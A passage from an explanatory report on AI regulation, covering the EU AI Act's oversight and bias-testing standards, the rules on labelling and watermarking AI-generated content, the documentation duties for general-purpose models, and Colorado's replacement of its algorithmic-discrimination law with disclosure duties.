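Article 14 requires the vendor to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. These duties apply to the tool's design, so a vendor could meet them even if every customer's recruiters accepted every score.

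Experiments suggest that recruiters often follow an AI system's advice even when it is discriminatory. In a study published in 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their decisions were less biased by gender, although their own biases still had an effect. In interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

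Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington reported a similar result the same year. They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

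Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported more encouraging results in a 2020 study of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

These findings are compatible. The hotline staff had their own information about each call, so they could notice a score that did not fit. Bias against a group is much harder to see in a single case. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of qualified men but only 70% of qualified women. It then rejects 30 of every 100 qualified women, instead of the 20 it would reject if it treated both groups equally well. A recruiter who rereads one of those 30 CVs may well see that the rejection was a mistake, but can't tell whether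 it was one of the ten extra rejections.

A vendor that wants oversight to work against bias therefore has to show recruiters totals for each group as well as individual scores. It could also have them rate a random sample of applications, including some the tool ranked low, before they see the scores. Otherwise they will mostly read CVs that the tool ranked near the top. Article 14 does not specifically require either feature.

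### Standards that arrived late

Articles 9 to 15 don't specify how much testing is "appropriate". The EU relies on harmonised standards to settle this. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts and opens them to public comment. The Commission then checks each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A company can use other methods, but it must show that they are good enough.

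The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records the delays to the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

Part of the difficulty was the quality of the drafts. When the Commission reviewed them all in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. It had also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would satisfy Article 17, which requires vendors to have a quality management system. Replying to a later inquiry, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act use different ideas of risk. ISO standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the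 Act is concerned with harm to people, so a vendor could manage its commercial risks very well and still sell a system that unfairly rejects qualified applicants.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard would skip the usual formal vote if its public comment round went well. Comments from that round would go into the next version. This saves months, but companies may start by following a text with known faults.

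The first standard, on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. A vendor that follows it is presumed to have the right procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting. The presumption does not cover whether the vendor's tool treats groups fairly, which falls under Article 10 and a different standard.

In 2024, researcher Philipp Guldimann and colleagues published COMPL-AI, which translates the Act's broad requirements into technical ones for language models and links them to existing benchmarks. They ran it on 12 prominent models and found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, as well as gaps in the benchmarks. COMPL-AI could help our vendor choose a language model to build on, but the vendor's instructions to the model, the jobs and the applicants also affect whether the finished product finds qualified women as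 often as qualified men. A good benchmark result also gives the vendor no presumption of compliance with the Act.

### The bias standard and its "bias profile"

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in autumn 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what it would require. The provider has to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights;
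2. choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
3. fix the errors it will tolerate before it tests anything;
4. record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

The first step is broader than New York's audit, which covers only sex and ethnicity. The Charter's list also includes age, disability, religion, language and sexual orientation.

Fixing the tolerance first matters because a company that already knows its results can always choose a tolerance that those results meet. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider. According to Napolitano, a test has to show that a system is acceptable, whereas the usual approach would presume it is acceptable until someone proved otherwise.

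This could make a large difference. Suppose the vendor will tolerate a gap of 5 percentage points between the shares of qualified men and qualified women that its tool recommends. In a test on 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women, the tool recommends 162 of the men (81%) and 158 of the women (79%). The gap is 2 points, with a standard error of about 4. An ordinary significance test would find no evidence of bias. But if the vendor has to show with 95% confidence that the true gap is below 5 points, the tool fails, because the upper limit (the measured gap plus 1.64 standard errors) is 8.6 points. With 1,000 qualified people of each sex and the same percentages, the standard error is 1.8 points and the upper limit is 4.9, so the tool just passes.

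Under an ordinary test, a vendor benefits from having little data, because a small sample rarely proves bias. Here the vendor has to show that its tool is acceptable, so it must collect more data. It may never have enough for small groups, such as applicants with a particular disability, and the standard will have to give it another way to show that the tool is acceptable for them.

The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. This gap is worrying because Amsterdam's Smart Check passed its tests after the reweighting, and its problems became clear only in live use.

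### Who decides what is fair?

Napolitano mainly objects that companies still choose what fairness means. The lender in the first chapter could truthfully report no gap on two measures while approving one group half as often as the other, and a vendor could likewise pick a metric that shows no gap. The draft standard states that a provider can't optimise all the metrics at once.

Some of the draft's wording supports the objection. The scope given in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This suggests that a company's own wishes help determine what counts as bias. But the scope "includes" such bias without being limited to it, and the Charter's categories apply whatever the company wants.

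Still, there is a good case for leaving the choice of metric to the provider. The Act covers many different uses, and a measure that suits one can do harm in another. If a disease is twice as common in one group, a diagnostic system that had to flag equal shares of both groups would either miss sick people or alarm healthy ones. The provider also knows best what its system does and what harm its errors cause. New York shows the danger of fixing the calculation by law, since auditors there have had to compare scores with a median that employers may never use. The provider's choice is also limited, because it has to defend the metric in writing before it sees the results, an authority can reject the defence, and anti-discrimination law applies whatever the technical file contains.

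Hardly anyone will read the justification, which weakens this defence. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so job applicants can't learn which measure a vendor picked or how large a gap it accepted. Finding discrimination then depends on outsiders. Napolitano recalls an investigation of Facebook job adverts by the campaign group Global Witness. In France, the platform showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although neither advert targeted a particular sex. The French equalities regulator found this discriminatory in October 2025. Meta had argued that its algorithms are simply meant to reach the people most interested in an advert, and it rejected the ruling.

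Publishing the chosen measure, the tolerance and the result would answer much of the objection without requiring everyone to use the same measure. This would add little work for a vendor, because the bias profile must already contain most of this information.

The Commission could also send the draft back. According to its reply, before citing a standard it checks, among other things, that the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests are reproducible. Under this draft, two vendors with identical tools could choose different measures and reach opposite results, so the Commission will have to decide whether a written justification is enough to keep a choice from being arbitrary.

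### Who writes the standards

A standard can shape what fairness means in practice, so it matters who drafts it. EU standards have traditionally covered things like the strength of a machine guard. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) accepted that bringing fundamental rights into product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge", and noted that its request to CEN and CENELEC stressed expertise in those rights.

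Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry in September 2025, summarises the group's allegations that the public could not see who sat on JTC 21, whose interests they represented or what the minutes recorded, and that big technology companies dominated the work. Anjinho added that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about rights as well as technical ones.

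The Commission replied that it does not have a list of the experts' employers. A survey by a JTC 21 task group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also argued that turning law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. Both points are reasonable, but a headcount is weak evidence of influence. Attending meetings for years is expensive, and the Commission acknowledged that organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms still struggle with the cost. The "independents" may also include consultants, and the complaint specifically asked for consultants to name their clients.

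The Commission added that the drafts are not yet law, so the EU court ruling that gives the public access to standards cited in the Official Journal does not cover them. This reasoning is legally coherent but does little to help critics, who want to know who proposed a clause while it can still be changed. They can comment on a draft during the public comment round, but by then the committee has settled most of it.

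Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's public notice two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put that request in its headline. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own confidentiality rules, so their openness depends largely on how hard the Commission presses them.

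### The argument over the delay

The high-risk rules for listed uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the new date gives our vendor another 16 months. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The European Union says it delayed the rules because standards and guidance were lacking and member states were slow to set up authorities. Without standards, every vendor would have had to decide how much testing was enough, and might have had to redo the work when the standards came out. Nobody would have checked the results without authorities in place. New York's experience supports the point about authorities, since a law that nobody enforces mostly burdens the companies that try to obey it.

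The main argument against the delay is that the tools are already in use. Employers can keep screening applicants with software that nobody has had to test under Article 10, and better standards later will not help a person whom a biased tool rejects in 2027. The two data protection bodies had asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for at least some duties, such as those on transparency. Postponement also favours vendors that did nothing over those that spent money to be ready by August 2026.

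More time will help only if the standards bodies use it to finish their work. The Commission originally proposed letting the rules start earlier if it found the standards and other support ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but will apply whether or not the bias standard is finished. If the Commission cites that standard in mid-2027, a vendor will have about six months to choose its metrics, gather perhaps a thousand qualified applicants from each group, and run the tests.

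A grace period could leave some tools outside the rules for much longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its tool before the December 2027 deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make the tool fairer. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. If it does not, a CV-screening tool, which needs retraining as jobs and applicants change, could be retrained without having to meet Articles 9 to 15.

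## EU rules on labelling AI output and documenting general-purpose models

The hiring-software vendor in the previous chapter has until December 2027 to test its tool for bias. But if the tool also interviews applicants by chat, the vendor has had to make sure since 2 August 2026 that they know they are talking to an AI. This is one of four transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk:

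| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system infers their emotions, or sorts them into categories, from biometric data |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes and some published text |

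The 2026 amending regulation gave providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. A chatbot already on sale in July had to identify itself from August, but its text could stay unmarked for another four months. That period has just ended, and a provider that still doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

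The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the authorities are likely to apply Article 50.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

A chatbot can meet the first duty by opening the conversation with a line such as "You are interacting with an AI system". The European Commission also lists notices that are not enough on their own, including a clause in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", a general statement that a website's services use AI, and a technical remark that the system uses "LLMs" (large language models).

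A company doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Merely having an employee who could step in doesn't remove the duty to tell them. But the duty doesn't apply if employees use AI to draft replies, then properly review and send them, because the customer is dealing with a person.

Disclosure is harder to handle for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract. The Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Its provider often can't predict which people it will contact, so the agent has to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human. The disclosure has to be part of the message, because the agent writes into other people's inboxes and web forms, where a banner wouldn't appear. An engineer could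 test this by giving the agent several hundred tasks and counting how many of its messages contain the disclosure, though Article 50 doesn't set a pass rate.

### Marking content so that software can detect it

For the second duty, providers can follow a voluntary code published in June 2026. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a provider should build. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate.

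By 18 November, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list.

According to the Commission's guidelines, providers don't have to mark source code, corrected spelling or translations, but they do have to mark AI-written summaries. Under the code, most images, audio, video and document files need both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

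Metadata are information attached to a file, in this case a record that an AI made or altered it. To sign the record, the provider's software calculates a hash, a short value that changes if anything in the file changes, and encrypts it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. According to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google uses a standard for this called C2PA. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, thinks the Code of Practice's optional measure on recording a file's origin refers to C2PA.

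A watermark is part of the content itself. In a simple version for images, a secret key assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, and the software changes each pixel's brightness by that amount, which nobody would notice on a scale of 256 levels. To detect the mark, the software subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by that pixel's secret sign and averages the products.

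In an unmarked image, the signs are unrelated to the picture, so the positive and negative results nearly cancel out. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels and the image has a million pixels, the average will usually be within about 0.05 of zero (50 divided by the square root of a million). In a marked image, the average will be about 1, or 20 times as far from zero. Commercial systems such as Google's SynthID use neural networks to add and read the mark, but they also rely on combining many changes that are each too small to notice.

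### How a text watermark works

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to go into the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several plausible candidates for the next one. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed using a secret key and the preceding token to select a new list of favoured tokens at each step. The software slightly raises the chance that the model picks a token from this list. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens.

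The detector then tests whether the text contains more tokens from the favoured list than chance would produce. Let *T* be the number of tokens, *g* the number from the favoured list and *r* the share expected from that list in unmarked text.

1. In unmarked text, each token has a chance *r* of being on the favoured list.
2. Count a favoured token as 1 and any other as 0. The average is *r*, and the variance is *r*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)*r*² = *r*(1 − *r*).
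3. If the tokens are independent, their averages and variances add up. The expected count is *rT*, the variance is *Tr*(1 − *r*), and the standard deviation is the square root of that.
4. Dividing the surplus of favoured tokens by the standard deviation gives the detector's score:

*z* = (*g* − *rT*) / √(*Tr*(1 − *r*))

Here are two texts from a system that favours half the vocabulary, so that *r* = 0.5:

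| | Long text | Short text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 25 |
| Favoured tokens found | 130 | 16 |
| Favoured tokens expected | 100 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation | 7.07 | 2.5 |
| *z* | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Chance of at least this many in unmarked text | About 1 in 75,000 | About 1 in 9 |

Favoured tokens make up nearly the same share of both texts (65% and 64%), but only the long one gives useful evidence. A detector that flagged every text with a score of 1.4 would wrongly flag many texts written by people.

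With 65% favoured tokens, the formula simplifies to *z* = 0.3 × √*T*, so a text needs about 178 tokens to reach a score of 4. This is consistent with the code, which exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens because current methods can't mark them reliably. A stronger watermark would work on shorter texts, but it would push the model towards less suitable words.

The third step is only an approximation. A text that repeats a phrase also repeats its favoured tokens, so a good detector counts a repeated phrase only once. Some texts also have little room for the mark because the model has little choice of words. If a user asks for the opening of a famous speech, for example, nearly every token is fixed in advance.

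### How reliable detection is

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' own test on texts of about 200 tokens, a detector with a threshold of 4 caught 98.4% of the marked texts. In theory, that threshold wrongly flags about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts. The test used unedited texts and a model that is small by today's standards.

User ratings of answers from Google's Gemini chatbot did not differ significantly with and without a watermark, according to a Google DeepMind study of nearly 20 million answers published in *Nature* in 2024. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that experts had rejected the complaint that watermarks make writing worse when Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude.

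Detectors that look for an AI-like style instead of a deliberate mark have done much worse. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and withdrew it that July. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven such detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. The researchers thought this was because non-native speakers tend to use a more limited vocabulary. A watermark detector should avoid this bias, since a plain style doesn't make anyone more likely to pick words from a secret list. The code treats style-based detection as an optional measure that does not yet meet the law's requirements.

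Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, Bontcheva and colleagues let signatories test their systems on internal ones. When humans wrote most of the texts, even an error rate that sounds low can make a large share of a detector's flags wrong. If 50,000 of a million texts are marked, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 45,000 texts correctly and 9,500 wrongly, so about one flag in six will be false.

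Marks can also be lost by accident or removed on purpose, so a negative result doesn't show that a human made the content. The checker may simply have used the wrong company's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example by adding a public signal that shows which detector to use.

Providers must generally offer detection free of charge, but the code lets them restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts, such as researchers, fact-checkers and educational institutions, because the results can mislead people. The restriction is sensible given the false alarms, but it leaves ordinary readers with no way to check a suspicious article.

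Little independent evidence exists on how many providers comply, since the grace period ended only days ago. In a 2025 study of 50 widely used image generators, Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%.

### Labelling deepfakes and published text

A machine-readable mark doesn't help someone scrolling through a news feed, so Article 50(4) requires an organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake to add a label people can see or hear. Korea's guideline similarly requires a written or spoken notice alongside an invisible mark, but the EU gives the two tasks to different parties.

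The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, so that something that could plausibly exist is enough. These are some of its examples:

| Deepfake | Not a deepfake |
|---|---|
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |
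| An advert that makes a product look better than it is | A real car, shown accurately, against an AI-generated background |
| A podcast that clones its regular presenters' voices | A radio broadcast with AI noise reduction |

The rules can apply even if a company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The company has to consider who is likely to see the content, including children and others who are easier to mislead. A court could find the Commission's reading of "existing" too broad, since a realistic but invented person doesn't exist in the ordinary sense.

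The code's standard label is an icon with the letters "AI". Deployers have to place it where people will notice it without clicking, and repeat it during a long video where possible, because some viewers join late. Films, satire and other clearly creative works can use a more discreet notice.

AI-generated text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A newspaper can leave the label off if an editor has reviewed the article and the publisher takes editorial responsibility. A quick grammar check doesn't count as a review. Readers can't tell from the article how carefully the editor read it, so an authority that doubts the review would have to ask the newspaper for evidence.

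The duty also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which is a large gap. Someone who fakes a video of a neighbour for fun doesn't have to label it under the Act, though other laws may forbid the video. The Act doesn't require online platforms that only distribute such content to label it, but the Commission encourages them to preserve the providers' marks.

Even a perfect label shows only where content came from, not whether it is true. A false video staged with actors would carry no AI label. Labels may also make unlabelled content more believable. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. If people take a missing AI label as a sign of authenticity, those who ignore the law will benefit.

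### What makers of general-purpose models must document

Many companies that have to comply with Article 50 build their products on someone else's general-purpose model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks, such as GPT or Gemini. Article 53 of the Act requires the makers of these models to document them. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market then have until August 2027. The maker has to produce several documents for different readers:

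| Document | Who gets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training, data, computing power, energy use and test results |
| Information for downstream companies | Companies that build systems on the model | What it can and can't do, and how to integrate it |
| Training-content summary | The public | The main sources of training data |

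Makers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and design public, don't have to produce the first two documents unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A separate code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a form for the technical details. Signatories must keep the form up to date and normally answer a downstream company's request for further information within 14 days. Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with Article 53. Meta later signed the code on marking, which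 covers a much narrower duty.

The documents for downstream companies matter to the hiring-software vendor. If its tool runs on a language model, the vendor can't describe the training data in its own technical file unless the model's maker shares some information about the data. The vendor will still have to test the finished tool for bias itself.

The public gets much less information. Under the AI Office's template for the training-content summary, makers describe their data sources in general terms and, for text collected from websites, list the top 10% of domains by amount of content (small companies can list fewer). A newspaper could learn from the list that its site was among the largest sources, but not which of its articles the maker had copied. If its site wasn't listed, the maker might still have used it.

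### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, before these duties applied, researchers have been measuring what the public can find out about general-purpose models, which researchers often call "foundation models". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each item it discloses, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used or how people use the model.

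The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They often published evaluations of a model's abilities and risks, but with too little detail for others to reproduce them. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

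Some of the 18-point fall may reflect changes in what was scored rather than companies becoming more secretive. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If five companies score 60 each and three newcomers score 20 each, the average drops from 60 to 45 even though the first five haven't changed. The researchers interpret the fall as a real deterioration, but comparing only the companies and questions common to both editions would test that better than the headline average does.

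Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models, had a more basic objection to the first edition. They argued that many of its indicators gave credit for the documentation of a commercial product, so a company could score well without letting anyone study its model, while an open research project lost points for lacking a product's policies. A simple total does have this weakness, since it gives a description of the training data the same weight as a minor policy document. Readers can avoid the problem by checking the individual indicators.

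The index also shows how little Article 53 requires makers to tell the public. A maker could give the authorities everything the law requires and still score poorly on the index, which counts only public information.

### Can anyone check the documents against the model?

A company earns a point on the index for disclosing how much computing power it used, even if the figure is wrong. Some kinds of claims can be checked more fully than others.

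Test results are the easiest to check, since an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. This only works if the outsider tests the same version. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta had released ranked much lower.

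Companies that host a model for others may also change it, for instance by compressing it to save money. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test to detect such changes. They sent the same prompts to a hosted model and to the original, and checked whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. Of 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, 11 failed. The test requires a trustworthy original for comparison. Meta had published Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but many leading developers keep theirs secret.

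Figures on training are harder to verify, but an official can check whether they are consistent. For a standard language model, the number of calculations in training is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Suppose a document gives 70 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens and 9 × 10²⁴ calculations. The formula gives 1.26 × 10²⁵ calculations, so at least one of the document's figures is probably wrong. Only the calculated figure would put the model above the threshold for systemic risk. A maker could still pass this check by understating the tokens as well.

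The training data are the hardest part to check. A model that reproduces a newspaper article word for word was almost certainly trained on it, but a model may also have been trained on articles it can't reproduce. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way for a maker to prove what it trained on. The maker saves copies of the model during training and commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data. An inspector can then repeat parts of the training and check whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. In the researchers' experiments, this exposed a wide range of false claims. But the maker has to keep the right records from the start and let the inspector see the data, and Article 53 doesn't require such a proof.

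Unlike the public, the AI Office can demand documents from a model's maker and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself, including through access to the source code. It has had these enforcement powers since August 2026 and could use them to rerun the maker's tests on the version customers use. It would still depend largely on the maker's records to check the list of training data.

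## Colorado: from a duty to prevent discrimination to a duty to disclose

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but kept the duty to look for bias, while Colorado dropped a similar duty before it applied. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*. From 1 January 2027, it will mainly require companies to document their tools, tell people about them and offer human review.

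Both laws cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and government services.

### One tenant-screening tool under both laws

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100 based on their income, credit history and past eviction cases. A landlord with 80 employees uses it to choose tenants. Under both laws, the software company is the developer and the landlord is the deployer.

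| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty on discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | None of its own |
| Developer's documents for the landlord | Training data, limits, and how it evaluated the tool and reduced discrimination | Intended uses, training data, known limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Developer's reports | To the attorney general and landlords, within 90 days of finding likely discrimination | To landlords, about significant updates |
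| Landlord's duty on discrimination | Reasonable care, a risk programme, and an impact assessment and review at least once a year | None of its own |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after a refusal | The principal reasons, including the tool's contribution | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days |
| Applicant's rights | Correction of wrong data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Correction of wrong data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
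| Landlord's records | Impact assessments, for three years after it stops using the tool | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

The 2024 act required the impact assessment to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination and describe what the landlord had done about them. Like the EU AI Act, it set no metric or pass mark, but the landlord had to check every year that the tool was not causing discrimination.

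Such a check might find that, of 500 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, 375 from group A (75%) and 275 from group B (55%) score at least 60, the landlord's pass mark. The impact ratio is 0.73. The developer then discovers that 20 rejected applicants from group A and 60 from group B missed the pass mark only because of eviction cases that a court had dismissed. If the tool ignored dismissed cases, 395 applicants from group A and 335 from group B would pass, and the ratio would rise to 0.85.

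The 2026 act does not require anyone to make this comparison. A rejected applicant may learn that an eviction case lowered the score and can have the record corrected if it is wrong. But the record may be accurate, because someone did file the case. The problem is how the tool uses the record, and the act does not give people a right to correct scores or predictions.

The developer must disclose "known" limitations and risks, whereas the 2024 act also covered reasonably foreseeable ones. A developer that has never compared its tool's results across groups has no known disparity to disclose, so the new wording gives it a reason not to test. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or state that they had done no testing. The department's August draft rules required neither.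 Stating that a tool was untested would cost the developer almost nothing and would help a landlord choose between two products.

Under the new act, a human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind a score, so engineers have to build the tool to report them for each applicant. The reviewer must also consider the original evidence, such as pay slips, and must not default to the score. Developers and landlords will probably need to record which version of the tool produced each score.

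The repeal makes less difference to small landlords. The 2024 act already exempted most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and impact assessment, if they didn't train the tool on their own data and met other conditions. The 2026 act has no exemption based on size.

### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

The 2024 act covered any AI output that helped make a decision and could change its outcome. The 2026 act applies only if the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants. The 2026 act doesn't cover a program that only summarises an applicant's references for a person to read.

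If a landlord automatically refuses every applicant who scores below 60, the act clearly applies. It is less clear whether it applies if a property manager sees a score of 41, reads the applicant's pay slips, calls their previous landlord and then refuses the application. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two possible standards in August. Under the first, the score is de minimis only if its effect was trivial or incidental, so the act could apply even if the phone call mattered far more. Under the second, the score may be de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role.

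The department chose the second standard in a revised draft on 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

Both standards presume that the score materially influenced the decision if the manager saw it before deciding and the decision was consistent with it. The landlord then has to show otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a manager may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. The objection has some force, because if the tool and the manager each reject 30% of applicants, they will agree about 58% of applicants even when their judgments are unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

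But only the landlord can know how the manager decided, so it makes sense for the landlord to provide the evidence. The software could hide the score until the manager has recorded a provisional decision. The landlord could then also see how often managers change their minds after learning the score.

Employers can avoid New York's audits by giving another criterion the same weight as the automated score, but this probably wouldn't let them avoid Colorado's requirements. The August draft includes an example notice to a rejected job applicant whose automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores.

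### The attorney general's rules

The 2026 act requires the attorney general, who heads the Department of Law, to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the department filed its first draft on 11 August and accepted comments until the public hearing on 26 October. It is unclear whether the department has since adopted a final version.

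The 2026 act dropped the requirement that a company state the principal reasons for a decision, but the August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore it. As in US credit law, the reasons would have to be specific. If a score was one of the reasons, the company would have to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because of a risk score of 82 out of 100.

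Under these rules, our landlord's notice might include: "We refused your application because a screening tool gave you 41 points out of 100. The score was based on your credit history and an eviction case from 2023. An employee reviewed the score and your application before we decided." A landlord could argue that the attorney general has no power to bring back a duty the legislature dropped. But the act directs the attorney general to clarify these notices so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information".

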